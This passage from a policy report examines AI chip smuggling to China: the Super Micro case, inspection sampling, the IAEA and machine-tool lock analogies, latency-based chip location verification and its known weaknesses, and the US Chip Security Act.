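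Liaw denies the charges (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial was to begin in November 2026, but in June the court postponed it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might produce documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). EconoTimes wrote on 1 December that Liaw was due in court on 3 May 2027, so the trial may have moved again.

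Super Micro is not a defendant and says it was a victim. In August 2026 its independent directors reported no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme, and the company dismissed some staff for breaking its policies. An earlier internal investigation, in 2024, had reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*), although prosecutors say the scheme was already under way by then.

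### How many servers should an inspector test?

Eleven transactions is a small sample. If one in ten of a company's export sales had been diverted, a random sample of 11 would have missed every diverted sale 31% of the time ($0.9^{11} \approx 0.31$). The same arithmetic shows how many servers in a warehouse an inspector needs to test.

Suppose a warehouse holds $N$ servers, of which $D$ are fake, and the inspector tests $n$ of them at random. The chance that every server tested is genuine is

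$$P(\text{miss}) = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{N-D-i}{N-i} \approx \left(1-\frac{D}{N}\right)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, the inspector has to bring this down to 5%. For the 2,107 servers in the August audit, the exact formula gives:

| Share of fakes | Number of fakes | Servers to test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21 | 279 |
| 10% | 211 | 29 |

At ten minutes a server, testing 29 would take about five hours, and testing 279 would take one person nearly six working days. A small team could catch large-scale substitution in an afternoon, but a smuggler who replaced only 20 servers would be much harder to catch. The inspector must choose which servers to test, because a sample picked by the warehouse manager would provide almost no evidence of whether any had been replaced.

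The calculation assumes that a test always exposes a fake. If it does so with probability $q$, the chance of missing them all becomes roughly

$$P(\text{miss}) \approx \left(1-q\,\frac{D}{N}\right)^n$$

If 10% of the servers are fake and the test detects a fake half the time, the inspector needs to test about 60 servers instead of 29. But if the test consists of reading a serial number, and someone has put the right sticker on each fake, $q$ is zero and the inspector will miss the fakes however many servers they check.

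Super Micro's auditors allegedly ran into this problem. They counted 2,107 servers, far more than any sampling plan would have required, but confirmed only that the objects looked like servers. If nearly all of them were dummies, as prosecutors allege, switching on a handful chosen at random would almost certainly have exposed the fraud.

### How nuclear inspectors do it

The IAEA faces a similar sampling problem when it checks that a country has not removed nuclear material from a civilian plant. The country declares how much material it has and where, and the operator keeps accounts of everything that enters and leaves. Inspectors compare the accounts with the stock, pick containers at random and measure what is inside.

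Sampling is worthwhile because inspectors measure what they sample. Uranium and plutonium give off characteristic radiation, so a drum of sand with the correct label would fail the test. Inspectors also plan for different sizes of fraud. A drum may be empty or contain the wrong substance, lack part of its contents, or lack an amount so small that only precise analysis can reveal it. A dummy server corresponds to the drum of sand, and a genuine server with four of its eight chips removed would correspond to a half-empty drum. An inspector who only saw that second server's lights come on would not notice the missing chips.

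Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, so inspectors don't have to measure its contents each time. Avellar and Grunewald describe newer equipment that houses cameras in tamper-indicating cases, and a system that adds laser scanners to detect movement around guarded items. Seals could suit chips waiting in a warehouse, where nobody needs to open the boxes, but would be less practical in a working data centre, where technicians regularly replace parts.

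In countries that have accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, inspectors can also generally get access to a location with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. These countries have agreed to the inspections by treaty, whereas BIS has to ask each time. The group at Company-1's warehouse knew about the December visit early enough to prepare for it.

BIS also has no declared inventory to check against. Its licence and shipping records show what a company has received over time but not what it has now, and ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Foreign data centres approved under the Data Center Validated End User programme, however, must keep such logs and report to BIS twice a year. Extending this duty to other large buyers would probably help more than sending more inspectors who don't know what should be there.

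An inventory can reveal a discrepancy without explaining it. Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's servers left about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Inspectors can also miss what they aren't shown. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors in Iraq concentrated on the sites the country had declared and missed its secret nuclear programme. The agency now uses a much wider range of information about each country. For chips, the equivalent would be payments, power bills and corporate records, since a diverter can show inspectors one well-run data centre and conceal another buyer.

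### Better tests on site

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but costly and intrusive, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. They propose that the company submit its inventory, a floor plan and the names of its representatives beforehand. Inspectors would check the representatives' credentials on arrival, which might have exposed Sun, who allegedly posed as a legal assistant. They would then pick servers at random, look for signs of tampering on the labels, and make sure the equipment worked.

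Powering on a server requires electricity, cooling and time. A warehouse may have enough power for only a few machines, but an inspector may need only a few. Seeing a server start is a fairly weak test, because a cheap computer inside the right case could light up and display a false inventory. The paper therefore suggests asking a sample of running chips for a cryptographic attestation, which uses a secret key inside each chip. A replica would not have this key. The next section explains how the same key can help locate a chip remotely.

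Inspectors can sometimes find a problem without testing anything or having a list of serial numbers. A building with too little room for the chips its tenant has bought is suspicious. Servers still in their boxes should also raise questions, because AI chips lose value quickly and a business would need a good reason to leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth in a warehouse for months.

### Inspections by video

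An auditor can inspect a data centre by video instead of travelling there. In one method, the data centre installs fixed cameras that identify themselves cryptographically, each within view of another so that nobody can tamper with one unseen. In the other, an employee carries a camera through the building while the auditor gives directions. Avellar and Grunewald give both methods a medium rating.

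The main danger is that AI could generate a convincing live video of a data centre that doesn't exist. The auditor can make this harder by asking staff to do things they could not have prepared for, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. An encrypted connection controlled by the auditor would also help.

These precautions show that the video is live, but they would not have helped much against Company-1's dummies, which were in a real warehouse. An inspector who asked over video to see random serial numbers could have seen the correct stickers on dummy servers. The inspector would need to have servers opened or switched on, so video works best as a follow-up at a site that somebody has already inspected in person.

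### Sending a chip back

Under another proposal, owners would send chips in for inspection instead of receiving a visit. BIS would pick the chips at random from a register of serial numbers and order their owners to send them to the nearest US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would examine the chips and return them. A missing or late chip would lead to an investigation.

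Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, though nobody has yet used it for export controls. A staged warehouse is less of a problem because the owner has to hand over a particular chip, which the examiner can take away for testing. BIS also doesn't have to negotiate access to a building, although the host government might still object to the United States collecting property from local companies.

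Removing chips for inspection seems a tolerable burden on owners, since data centres already replace chips that fail. A study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois found that about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. BIS could lend owners a chip while it examined theirs. Removing a chip would be harder from a densely packed, liquid-cooled rack than from an older server.

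By the same sampling arithmetic, one request should be enough to catch a company that has diverted all its chips. If it has diverted 1% of 2,107 chips, BIS would need to call in 279 to have a 95% chance of requesting at least one diverted chip. Calling in that many would considerably disrupt an honest owner. BIS could instead ask for a few chips every month, so that the chance of detection grows over time.

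A smuggler might also be able to get a chip back before the deadline if the Chinese customer co-operated, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier, whose records would show where it collected the parcel. The smuggler could still carry the chip back by hand first, but would have to do so for every request, and the customer would have to keep agreeing to switch off a server at a day's notice.

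The largest obstacle is that the register doesn't exist. BIS would need to know who owned each chip after every resale, including sales between foreign companies. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a swapped serial number. The paper suggests starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

### Who should inspect?

Because BIS has so few officers abroad, Avellar and Grunewald propose letting private auditors do many of these checks. BIS would accredit the firms and receive their reports, and could make an audit a condition of export. An auditor with an office in Kuala Lumpur could visit a data centre several times a year, while a BIS agent might never go. The firms could also employ engineers who, unlike most of the agents in GAO's survey, know the equipment.

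Private firms doing the inspections would still need access. A host government can stop a private auditor as easily as it can stop an American official, though it may be less inclined to do so if the visit is part of a commercial contract. The seller could include a right to inspect in the sales contract and stop supplying a customer that refused.

Making sure auditors are independent is harder. Prosecutors say Super Micro's audits failed partly because insiders arranged for a friendly auditor, and EconoTimes reports that one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in South-East Asia. Super Micro's employees worked for a company with billions of dollars in sales at stake. An outside firm would have a similar conflict of interest if the exporter chose it, paid it and could replace it after a bad report.

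BIS could reduce that conflict by assigning auditors itself, paying them from a common fund that exporters contribute to, and rotating them among customers. It could also send its own agents to repeat a small random share of the audits, and it could withdraw accreditation from firms that missed obvious fakes. An auditor that passed 2,107 dummies would then risk its whole business, but BIS would still need enough competent agents to repeat the audits.

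## Can a chip prove where it is?

An auditor sees a chip only on the day of the visit. If the chip could supply evidence of its location, BIS or the seller could check daily without asking for access to the building. Machine tool makers have fitted their products with a simpler safeguard for nearly twenty years.

### Machine tools that lock when moved

Nuclear suppliers control exports of the most accurate machine tools because these tools can cut parts for centrifuges and bombs. A relocation detector is a sensor that shuts down such a machine if somebody moves it. The owner then needs a new pass code from the manufacturer to restart the machine.

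Japanese makers introduced the detectors themselves. American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* reports that Mazak began fitting them to every new machine, although the head of its American company accepted that some customers might be reluctant to buy. In March 2007, after a series of suspected export offences, Japan's trade ministry, METI, wrote to exporters and welcomed the introduction of detectors by some machine-tool companies.

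METI then gave exporters a reason to use the detectors. A buyer of a nuclear-listed machine tool had to pledge not to move or resell it without the exporter's consent. Under a METI notice of October 2010, a buyer whose machine had a detector could move the machine within the country without that consent, as long as the owner and user stayed the same. In return, the maker had to guarantee that the machine would stop working if it left the floor where it was installed, even for another floor of the same building. The maker also kept the password and could release it only with the exporter's agreement.

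In March 2014 METI began requiring detectors for some "stock sales", in which a dealer abroad buys machines before it has a customer for them. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises industry on export controls, said in a 2015 petition that METI acted because breaches of the pledges kept occurring. The change opened stock sales to China and India, but it also required detectors for sales to Singapore, Malaysia and five other places that had not needed them. CISTEC asked METI to exempt those seven. It reported complaints that a detector made small lathes uncompetitive, and that companies without a local service network had to fly staff out from Japan to enter a password.

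The detectors work in different ways. *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), a notice from the Japanese builders' association JMTBA, describes a system that stops the machine after strong vibration or a move. DMG MORI's *Export Control* describes one that uses GPS. The company registers the site's coordinates and the name of the employee who will visit. That employee takes a second reading at the site and unlocks the machine only if it matches the registered coordinates. If a dealer diverts a machine on the way, it should therefore arrive locked.

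There is little public evidence of how much diversion the detectors have stopped. In an October 2021 petition, CISTEC and the builders' association acknowledged that machine tools accounted for nearly all breaches of buyers' pledges. They asked METI not to count moving a machine as a breach if its detector had tripped, since the machine could no longer cut anything. They are unlikely to have asked unless detectors were tripping in practice, but they gave no figures. METI evidently still values the devices, because in 2025 it extended a bulk licence, which covers many shipments, to detector-equipped machines bound for some countries.

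Western machine tools in Russia's weapons plants don't necessarily show that the locks fail, because many of the tools may have had no detector. StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence identified 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian weapons plants. About 80% of the tools probably arrived before the full-scale invasion of 2022. In Militarnyi's *Turkish Intermediaries Facilitate Supply of European Machine Tools to Russia’s Defense Industry*, DMG Mori says that its lock has been standard worldwide only since January 2024 and that it can't track older machines without one. DMG Mori (2024) has also said it cannot rule out that third parties took its machines to Russia illegally.

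The locks do inconvenience honest owners. Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* describes a man who owned his Mori Seiki milling machine outright but could not restart it after a move until the manufacturer supplied a code.

### How a reply limits distance

A chip could in principle carry a GPS receiver too, but it would need an antenna with a view of the sky, and attackers can fake GPS signals. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* instead favours measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. This is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and enforcers mostly need to know which country a chip is in.

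The method relies on attestation, the cryptographic check that inspectors could also use to expose a replica. Nvidia's H100 already has the basic parts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes secret keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, a start-up check that the firmware (the chip's built-in software) carries a valid signature, and a way to send signed reports to an outside computer. Nvidia built these features for cloud customers who want to protect their data.

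O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, set out how a location check would work:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is different each time.
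4. The server converts the delay into a distance.
5. Other landmark servers do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of the resulting circles.

The fourth step depends on the speed of light. Light covers about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum and about two-thirds of that in optical fibre, which is 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 km of distance. If $t$ is the round-trip time and $c_f$ the speed of light in fibre, the chip can be no further away than

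$$d_{\max} = \frac{c_f\,t}{2} \approx 100\ \text{km/ms} \times t$$

Routers and the chip itself also add delay. The server can safely ignore this delay because it can only make the calculated distance too large.

### A landmark in Singapore

Suppose a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark server in Singapore. Hainan island, in the far south of China, is about 2,000 km from the server, Shenzhen about 2,600 km and Beijing about 4,500 km.

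| Round-trip time | Greatest possible distance | What the reply rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 8 ms | 800 km | Hainan, Shenzhen and Beijing |
| 22 ms | 2,200 km | Shenzhen and Beijing, but not all of Hainan |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | Beijing, but not Shenzhen |

A reply in 8 ms shows that the chip is within 800 km. That rules out mainland China but doesn't prove that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, since parts of Indonesia are also in range.

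A reply in 40 ms doesn't establish where a chip is. The chip could be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Kuala Lumpur, with its reply slowed by a congested router, an indirect network route or a deliberate delay by the owner. Network delays vary, but they can only lengthen a reply, so one quick reply is enough to rule out China. The server can therefore send a hundred challenges and use the fastest reply.

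A regulator therefore can't wait for proof that a chip is in China, because a smuggler can always delay the chip's reply. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the regulator could assume a chip is in a restricted place if the measurements can't rule that out. This would be fair to honest owners only if they had a landmark near enough to pass the test easily. A landmark in Hong Kong would help less. It could expose a smuggler in Shenzhen whose chip answered in 2 ms, but anyone who knew how the test worked would add a delay.

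### Could an attacker answer faster?

In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) says attackers can add delay but not reduce it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker could produce unusually fast replies by using satellites or renting unused cable, known as "dark fibre". Who is right depends on how the server converts reply time into distance.

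If the server uses the 100 km rule, a private cable doesn't help a chip in Shenzhen, because even a perfectly straight cable to Singapore would need 26 ms for the round trip. Signals travel about 50% faster through air and space than through fibre, so a server designed to allow for radio and satellite links would use 150 km per millisecond. The 8 ms reply would then put the chip within 1,200 km of Singapore, still well short of Hainan.

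But some methods estimate distance from the speed of ordinary internet traffic, which is slower and less direct than a signal through a straight cable. These estimates are more precise for chips on ordinary connections, but an operator can make a chip seem closer by using a faster one. Suppose the server's estimate assumes that replies in the region cover about 50 km per millisecond, as they usually do. A chip in Shenzhen that replied over a private line in 30 ms would seem to be 1,500 km from Singapore, and so outside China. Dorsey's claim holds for the physical limit but not for these estimates.

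A smuggler could also leave a small computer in Kuala Lumpur to receive each challenge and forward it to the chip in China. A check of internet addresses would show a Malaysian customer. The timing would still reveal the relay, because the signature has to come from the chip, and the trip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and back adds at least 25 ms. This works only if the regulator requires a fast reply. If it accepted 40 ms to accommodate owners with poor connections, the relay could pass.

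Stealing the key would be more damaging. If the owner could copy a chip's private key to another device, that device could answer every challenge from Kuala Lumpur while the real chip worked in Shenzhen. No timing measurement would reveal the substitution. Nvidia's protections are meant to stop this, but Ansari finds a substantial, though narrowing, gap between attestation for cloud security and attestation that could resist a state that physically held the chips. Researchers have repeatedly broken comparable protections in Intel's processors. Extracting keys one by one from several thousand chips might still be too slow for a smuggler, but a flaw that exposed keys through software would be much easier to exploit.

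An attacker could also target the landmark servers by flooding one with traffic, altering its clock, or working with an internet provider to distort the measurements used to calibrate it. Avellar and Grunewald add that whoever controls a landmark can falsify the travel times. The usual defence is to have many well-protected servers, so that no single one determines the result. O'Gara and colleagues cite a protocol that still works when attackers control a certain share of the servers.

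### Chips that do not answer

A chip can answer a challenge only when it is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method therefore reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers usually divert them. DMG MORI's machine tools are better protected at this stage because they arrive locked and need a visit from the manufacturer to unlock them, while an H100 works for anyone who plugs it in.

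Investigators have used ordinary trackers to cover part of this gap. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in shipments of advanced chips they considered at high risk of diversion. A hidden tracker can show that a crate has reached a warehouse in Shenzhen, but a smuggler who finds the tracker can leave it in Malaysia, and agents can put trackers in only a small share of shipments.

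A chip's failure to reply can still be informative if somebody knows when it should have come online. In the Super Micro case, the alleged dummy servers could not have signed a reply. Company-1 could have said that the servers were awaiting installation, and for a few weeks nobody could have proved otherwise. A regulator would need a register of chips, a deadline for each chip's first reply and a rule for what happens if a chip misses it. Such a deadline would also have helped establish where the chips missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed were.

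Some legitimate data centres would fail the test because they are "air-gapped", or kept off the internet for security. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how a location check could work there. The owner might allow a single, tightly restricted connection for the challenges, or accept physical inspections instead.

### Sites near a border

Malaysia and Singapore are fairly easy places to check because they are far from China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to respond to a landmark server in the city within about 1.4 ms, including delays in routers and inside the chip, to show that it isn't in China.

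A landmark in the same building might do that, but the data centre's owner could then tamper with it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using satellites for such sites. Some satellite services authenticate their signals, which makes them harder to fake than GPS. The owner would have to install antennas, and might also need a secure clock near the chips to prevent anyone from replaying a recorded signal.

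### The H100 demonstrations

Engineers have tried delay-based verification on H100s. Avellar and Grunewald call the result a successful but "rudimentary" prototype, and Dorsey says the method can achieve country-level precision without hardware changes. Neither source gives reply times, distance errors or false-alarm rates, or describes an attempt to fool the system. The demonstrations are good evidence that an H100 can sign and return a challenge, but weaker evidence that the check would work across thousands of sites whose owners might want it to fail. O'Gara and colleagues still list accuracy in different regions and scaling to millions of chips as open questions.

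IAPS concludes that a software-only version is feasible and relatively cheap. Drawing on the same research, Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari cites that research for a lower total of under $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. Even the highest figure, $12.5 million a year, is roughly the price of 45 servers in the Earthmade indictment.

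Chips with Nvidia's newer security features, including the H100, the H200 and the Blackwell generation, are the most likely to benefit from a firmware update. The A100 predates those features. The manufacturer would have to make sure each chip had its own protected key and add software to exchange messages with the landmarks. A single update could cover every H100, but somebody has to install it. A Chinese buyer of smuggled H100s has no reason to install it and would expose itself by doing so. For chips already sold, the update would mainly let honest owners prove where their chips are, and the regulator could then concentrate on the chips that had not responded. DMG MORI faces the same limitation with the older machines it sold without a lock.

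Ansari rates the software version as "near-term", which means it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Ansari rates versions built into tamper-resistant hardware as one stage less ready, because they still need research and development. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and, unlike a visit, not invasive.

### Nvidia's optional software

Nvidia is developing a commercial version. Its fleet-management service uses an agent, a small program that the data-centre operator installs to report on the condition of its chips. Avellar and Grunewald say Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on location verification, which would estimate where a chip is from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The feature will reportedly come first to Blackwell chips.

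The service is optional, and Rajaraman and colleagues note that the operator can disable or remove the agent. An honest company might use it to keep track of its equipment, but a company planning to divert chips wouldn't use it. Nvidia has reportedly decided to make some prospective cloud partners enrol, which gives them a commercial reason to keep the agent running. But this requirement doesn't stop a partner from enrolling half its chips and selling the rest, unless Nvidia compares the number of chips reporting with the number it sold.

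Nvidia would also control the servers and the results, so a regulator that depended on them would be relying on the company whose sales it was checking. The US government could avoid this by running its own landmarks or by having independent auditors examine Nvidia's. Dorsey argues that the main thing missing is a requirement to use such technology, which the proposed Chip Security Act would introduce.

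### Timing a chip by 5G

In a November 2026 paper, Rajaraman and fellow engineers at Texas A&M University propose a location check that does not use the internet. Their design, 5G CATS, puts a mobile-phone radio, a cryptographic engine and a lock inside the same sealed package as the AI chip. A licensed carrier would run a private 5G cell at each approved data centre, so that the chip's owner would not control it. The cell's base station would replace the landmark, and the owner's computers would never handle the messages.

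A smuggler could still take the chip to China and relay its radio traffic through a long cable to the approved cell. This adds 1 ms for every 100 km, but the verifier will notice only if honest replies don't vary by more than that. If $T$ is the slowest reply the verifier accepts and $T_{\min}$ the fastest reply from an honest chip, an attacker can hide a relay of about

$$d_{\text{hide}} = \frac{c_f\,(T - T_{\min})}{2}$$

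The engineers tested the idea in a computer simulation of 20 cells, with 1,000 checks in each. Every cell had one chip, 300 metres from the base station, and no other traffic. They set $T$ so that 99.9% of honest replies would pass, and compared their design with an ordinary 5G service.

| | Ordinary 5G | 5G CATS |
|---|---|---|
| Median round trip | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
| Slowest accepted reply ($T$) | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
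| Spread ($T - T_{\min}$) | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Relay an attacker might hide | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Relay length at which every check fails | 2,000 km | 300 km |

The two distances for ordinary 5G differ so much because the first is a worst case, based on the two fastest of 20,000 honest replies.

Ordinary 5G does badly because a device has to wait its turn to transmit, which came only every 10 ms in the simulated network. A 750 km relay delays the reply by 7.5 ms, but the reply often still goes out in the same turn, so the median round trip grew by less than 1 ms. 5G CATS uses a low-latency service meant for uses such as remote surgery and automated machinery, which gives the chip a turn every 1.25 ms. The result depends heavily on how the carrier sets up the cell. With time slots four times as long, an attacker could hide a relay of 973 km instead of 260 km.

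### Locking a chip that fails

5G CATS builds on PowerCATS, an earlier design by some of the same engineers, which sends its timing signals over the power line. If a PowerCATS chip fails a check, it erases the key it needs to start up and never works again. This rule is hard to use with a limit that one in a thousand honest replies will miss. When the engineers applied it to their simulated 5G CATS replies, it permanently disabled 11 of the 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks.

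5G CATS instead gives the chip a short lease each time it passes a check. If the lease runs out, the chip stops computing until it passes again. The verifier flags a chip that misses nine or more of its last 1,000 checks, which should happen to an honest chip about once in a million runs of 1,000 checks if its misses are independent. In the replayed data, this rule flagged none of the honest chips and all of those relayed from 100 km or more. It flagged 14 of the 20 relayed from 50 km.

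The paper also compares how far the verifier can be from the chip and still detect an attacker 3,000 km away. The limit is 1,410 km for 5G CATS and between 291 and 619 km for PowerCATS, depending on its settings. The comparison is rough because the PowerCATS figures come from a formula that assumes no queues and a constant error rate, although power lines are noisy, while the 5G figures come from a simulated cell with nothing else on it.

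Real cells could do better or worse than the simulation. It left out two features of the low-latency service that should shorten the delay, but also competing traffic and obstacles between the chip and the base station. The simulation also omitted the planned check against the carrier's records, which is supposed to catch a fake base station. The engineers don't yet know how many chips one cell could handle, and a large data centre has many thousands.

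Neither design would help with chips already in use. PowerCATS needs a lock on the chip and circuits that can communicate over the power line. 5G CATS needs the radio, the cryptographic engine and the lock inside the package, as well as a private cell at every site. Chip designers would have to build this hardware into a future generation, which would take years to replace today's chips. Because a 5G CATS chip stops when its lease runs out, a long fault at the carrier would shut down even a data centre that follows the rules.

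The extra precision would matter more in northern Vietnam, where relays from China could be shorter, than in Malaysia. A relay from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur would be about 2,500 km long, and in the simulation the check rejected every relay of 2,000 km or more, even over ordinary 5G. An internet check with a nearby landmark might therefore be enough for Malaysia. The lock would help everywhere, because a delay measurement can flag a diverted chip but can't stop it from running.

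### A known address and an unknown user

A chip that passes every location check may still be used by a forbidden customer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips is a Mirage* describes a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would take the same time to reply to a location check in either case.

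The article also argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, partly because they sit inside servers in opaque, many-layered facilities. This objection is less convincing against delay-based checks, because the cryptographic key is inside the chip and the layers of equipment and ownership around it don't matter much as long as a message can get through. But the article is right that knowing where a chip is means little without knowing who uses it.

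Renting is the clearest example. If all the chips behind Megaspeed's deals with Alibaba's subsidiary stayed in Malaysia and Indonesia, a perfect location check would have found nothing wrong. Attestation can prove which chip is responding and whether its firmware is genuine, but it doesn't identify the tenant, and on its own it can't show what the chip is computing.

Location checks would be most useful against smugglers who physically move chips to China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that they would help regulators identify suspicious activity and direct their limited resources to it. BIS could send its few overseas officers first to the companies whose chips had stopped responding or responded too slowly. If chips responded promptly from Johor, BIS would still have to ask the data centre who was renting them.

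## Should the law require checks on where chips are?

A buyer who plans to divert chips won't volunteer to have them located. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would therefore make the Commerce Department require some kind of check on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Its supporters and critics often argue about different versions of the bill, because members of Congress have rewritten it substantially since May 2025 and some common arguments apply only to the first version.

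### The bill of May 2025

Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced the *Chip Security Act*, which gave Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification. After that, nobody could export, re-export or transfer a listed AI chip abroad unless the chip had a mechanism for verifying its location. The bill allowed any technique that was feasible on the date of enactment.

Commerce also had 180 days to require anyone with a licence "or other authorization" for such chips to tell BIS promptly of credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. That wording might have missed many of the exports that mattered. In 2025 most sales to Malaysia needed no licence, and it is unclear whether such a sale would count as having "other authorization".

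The bill also required Commerce to study, within a year, workload verification (checking what a chip is computing) and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If Commerce found any of these mechanisms appropriate, it had two more years to make them compulsory. One obvious modification is a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely. The bill set no limit on kill switches, so it was reasonable in 2025 to fear that they would become compulsory.

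### More time and more ways to comply

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the bill in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions. The revision doubled the deadline to a year. Commerce would no longer have to require location verification specifically, only a mechanism that could, to the maximum extent practicable, reliably show whether a chip had illegally gone to a "destination of concern". Commerce would choose from about four acceptable mechanisms, including location pings and on-site audits.

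In June 2026 Huizenga offered a third version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the House's annual defence bill. Commerce would first assess which mechanisms would work and what they would cost. It would have to report to Congress within 210 days, propose a rule within 270 and issue the final rule within a year. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, those deadlines would fall in late July, late September and late December 2027.

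| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification for every listed chip, within 180 days | A check for illegal diversion, within a year, so far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
| Methods | Any feasible way to verify location | Audits or inventories, company attestations, pings to a landmark server, or others that Commerce finds convincing |
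| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a check fails to rule out diversion |
| Kill switches | No limit | No instruction to require them |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver | None | Commerce may waive any requirement under strict conditions |

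The amendment is weaker in most respects. It changes "shall" to "may" for both reporting and later mechanisms, and drops the study of workload verification. It also leaves out chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, and any chip inside the United States. It doesn't direct Commerce to require hardware changes, so a design like 5G CATS would have to come from somewhere else. The rule would cover chips already abroad only if their owners re-exported or transferred them.

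However, Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce gather more information. Under the 2025 bill, licence holders had to report only once they learned of something wrong. Under the amendment, Commerce could require a report if a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was outside forbidden countries, once the owner had had reasonable time to fix a fault. That suits timing checks, since a slow reply can't prove that a chip is in China. Commerce could also demand data from anyone who designs, makes, sells, distributes or guards the chips, and keep a record of each chip's location and current user. Random recalls and deadlines for a chip's first reply would need such a record.

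### Where the bill stands

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, and members attach unrelated measures to it because it nearly always becomes law. The House passed its version for fiscal 2027, H.R. 8800, on 22 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Leaders of the two chambers then had to agree on a common text.

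On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the Chip Security Act and two other export bills. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's was the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act concerns chip-making equipment.

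As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text, though Bloomberg expected it within days. The Chip Security Act was not yet law, and its final wording could follow the March version, the June amendment or neither. Faisal describes a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the text still allows a choice of methods. Congress can also drop such measures late, as it did in 2025 when it left another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, out of that year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

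### What would have happened to Company-1?

Supporters mainly argue that smuggling is widespread, which few people now dispute, and that existing checks miss it. On the day Scott gave his approval, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to Scott's committee that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Whether the act would catch smugglers depends on which method Commerce picks. The Super Micro case, in which Company-1 allegedly bought servers for customers in China, is a useful test.

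Under the June amendment, Commerce could accept periodic attestations that all of a company's chips are accounted for. These could come from a business headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable. The American company would have to certify, in a way Commerce can verify, that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This arrangement would suit Microsoft's own data centres. Company-1 would have qualified only if Commerce had considered it reliable. But the amendment doesn't mention ownership, so a Chinese-owned company in San Jose, such as RiCloud, could at least apply to certify its own chips abroad.

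Commerce could instead have relied on audits, but Company-1 was audited and allegedly filled its warehouses with dummy servers to fool the auditors. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating goods before the auditors arrived. Commerce could fix this by requiring unannounced visits in its rule, but it would also have to require auditors to test the servers instead of just counting them.

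Neither the dummy servers nor the real ones in China could have passed a ping check. If Commerce had also adopted the optional reporting duty and set a deadline for the first reply, someone would have had to tell BIS, perhaps within weeks.

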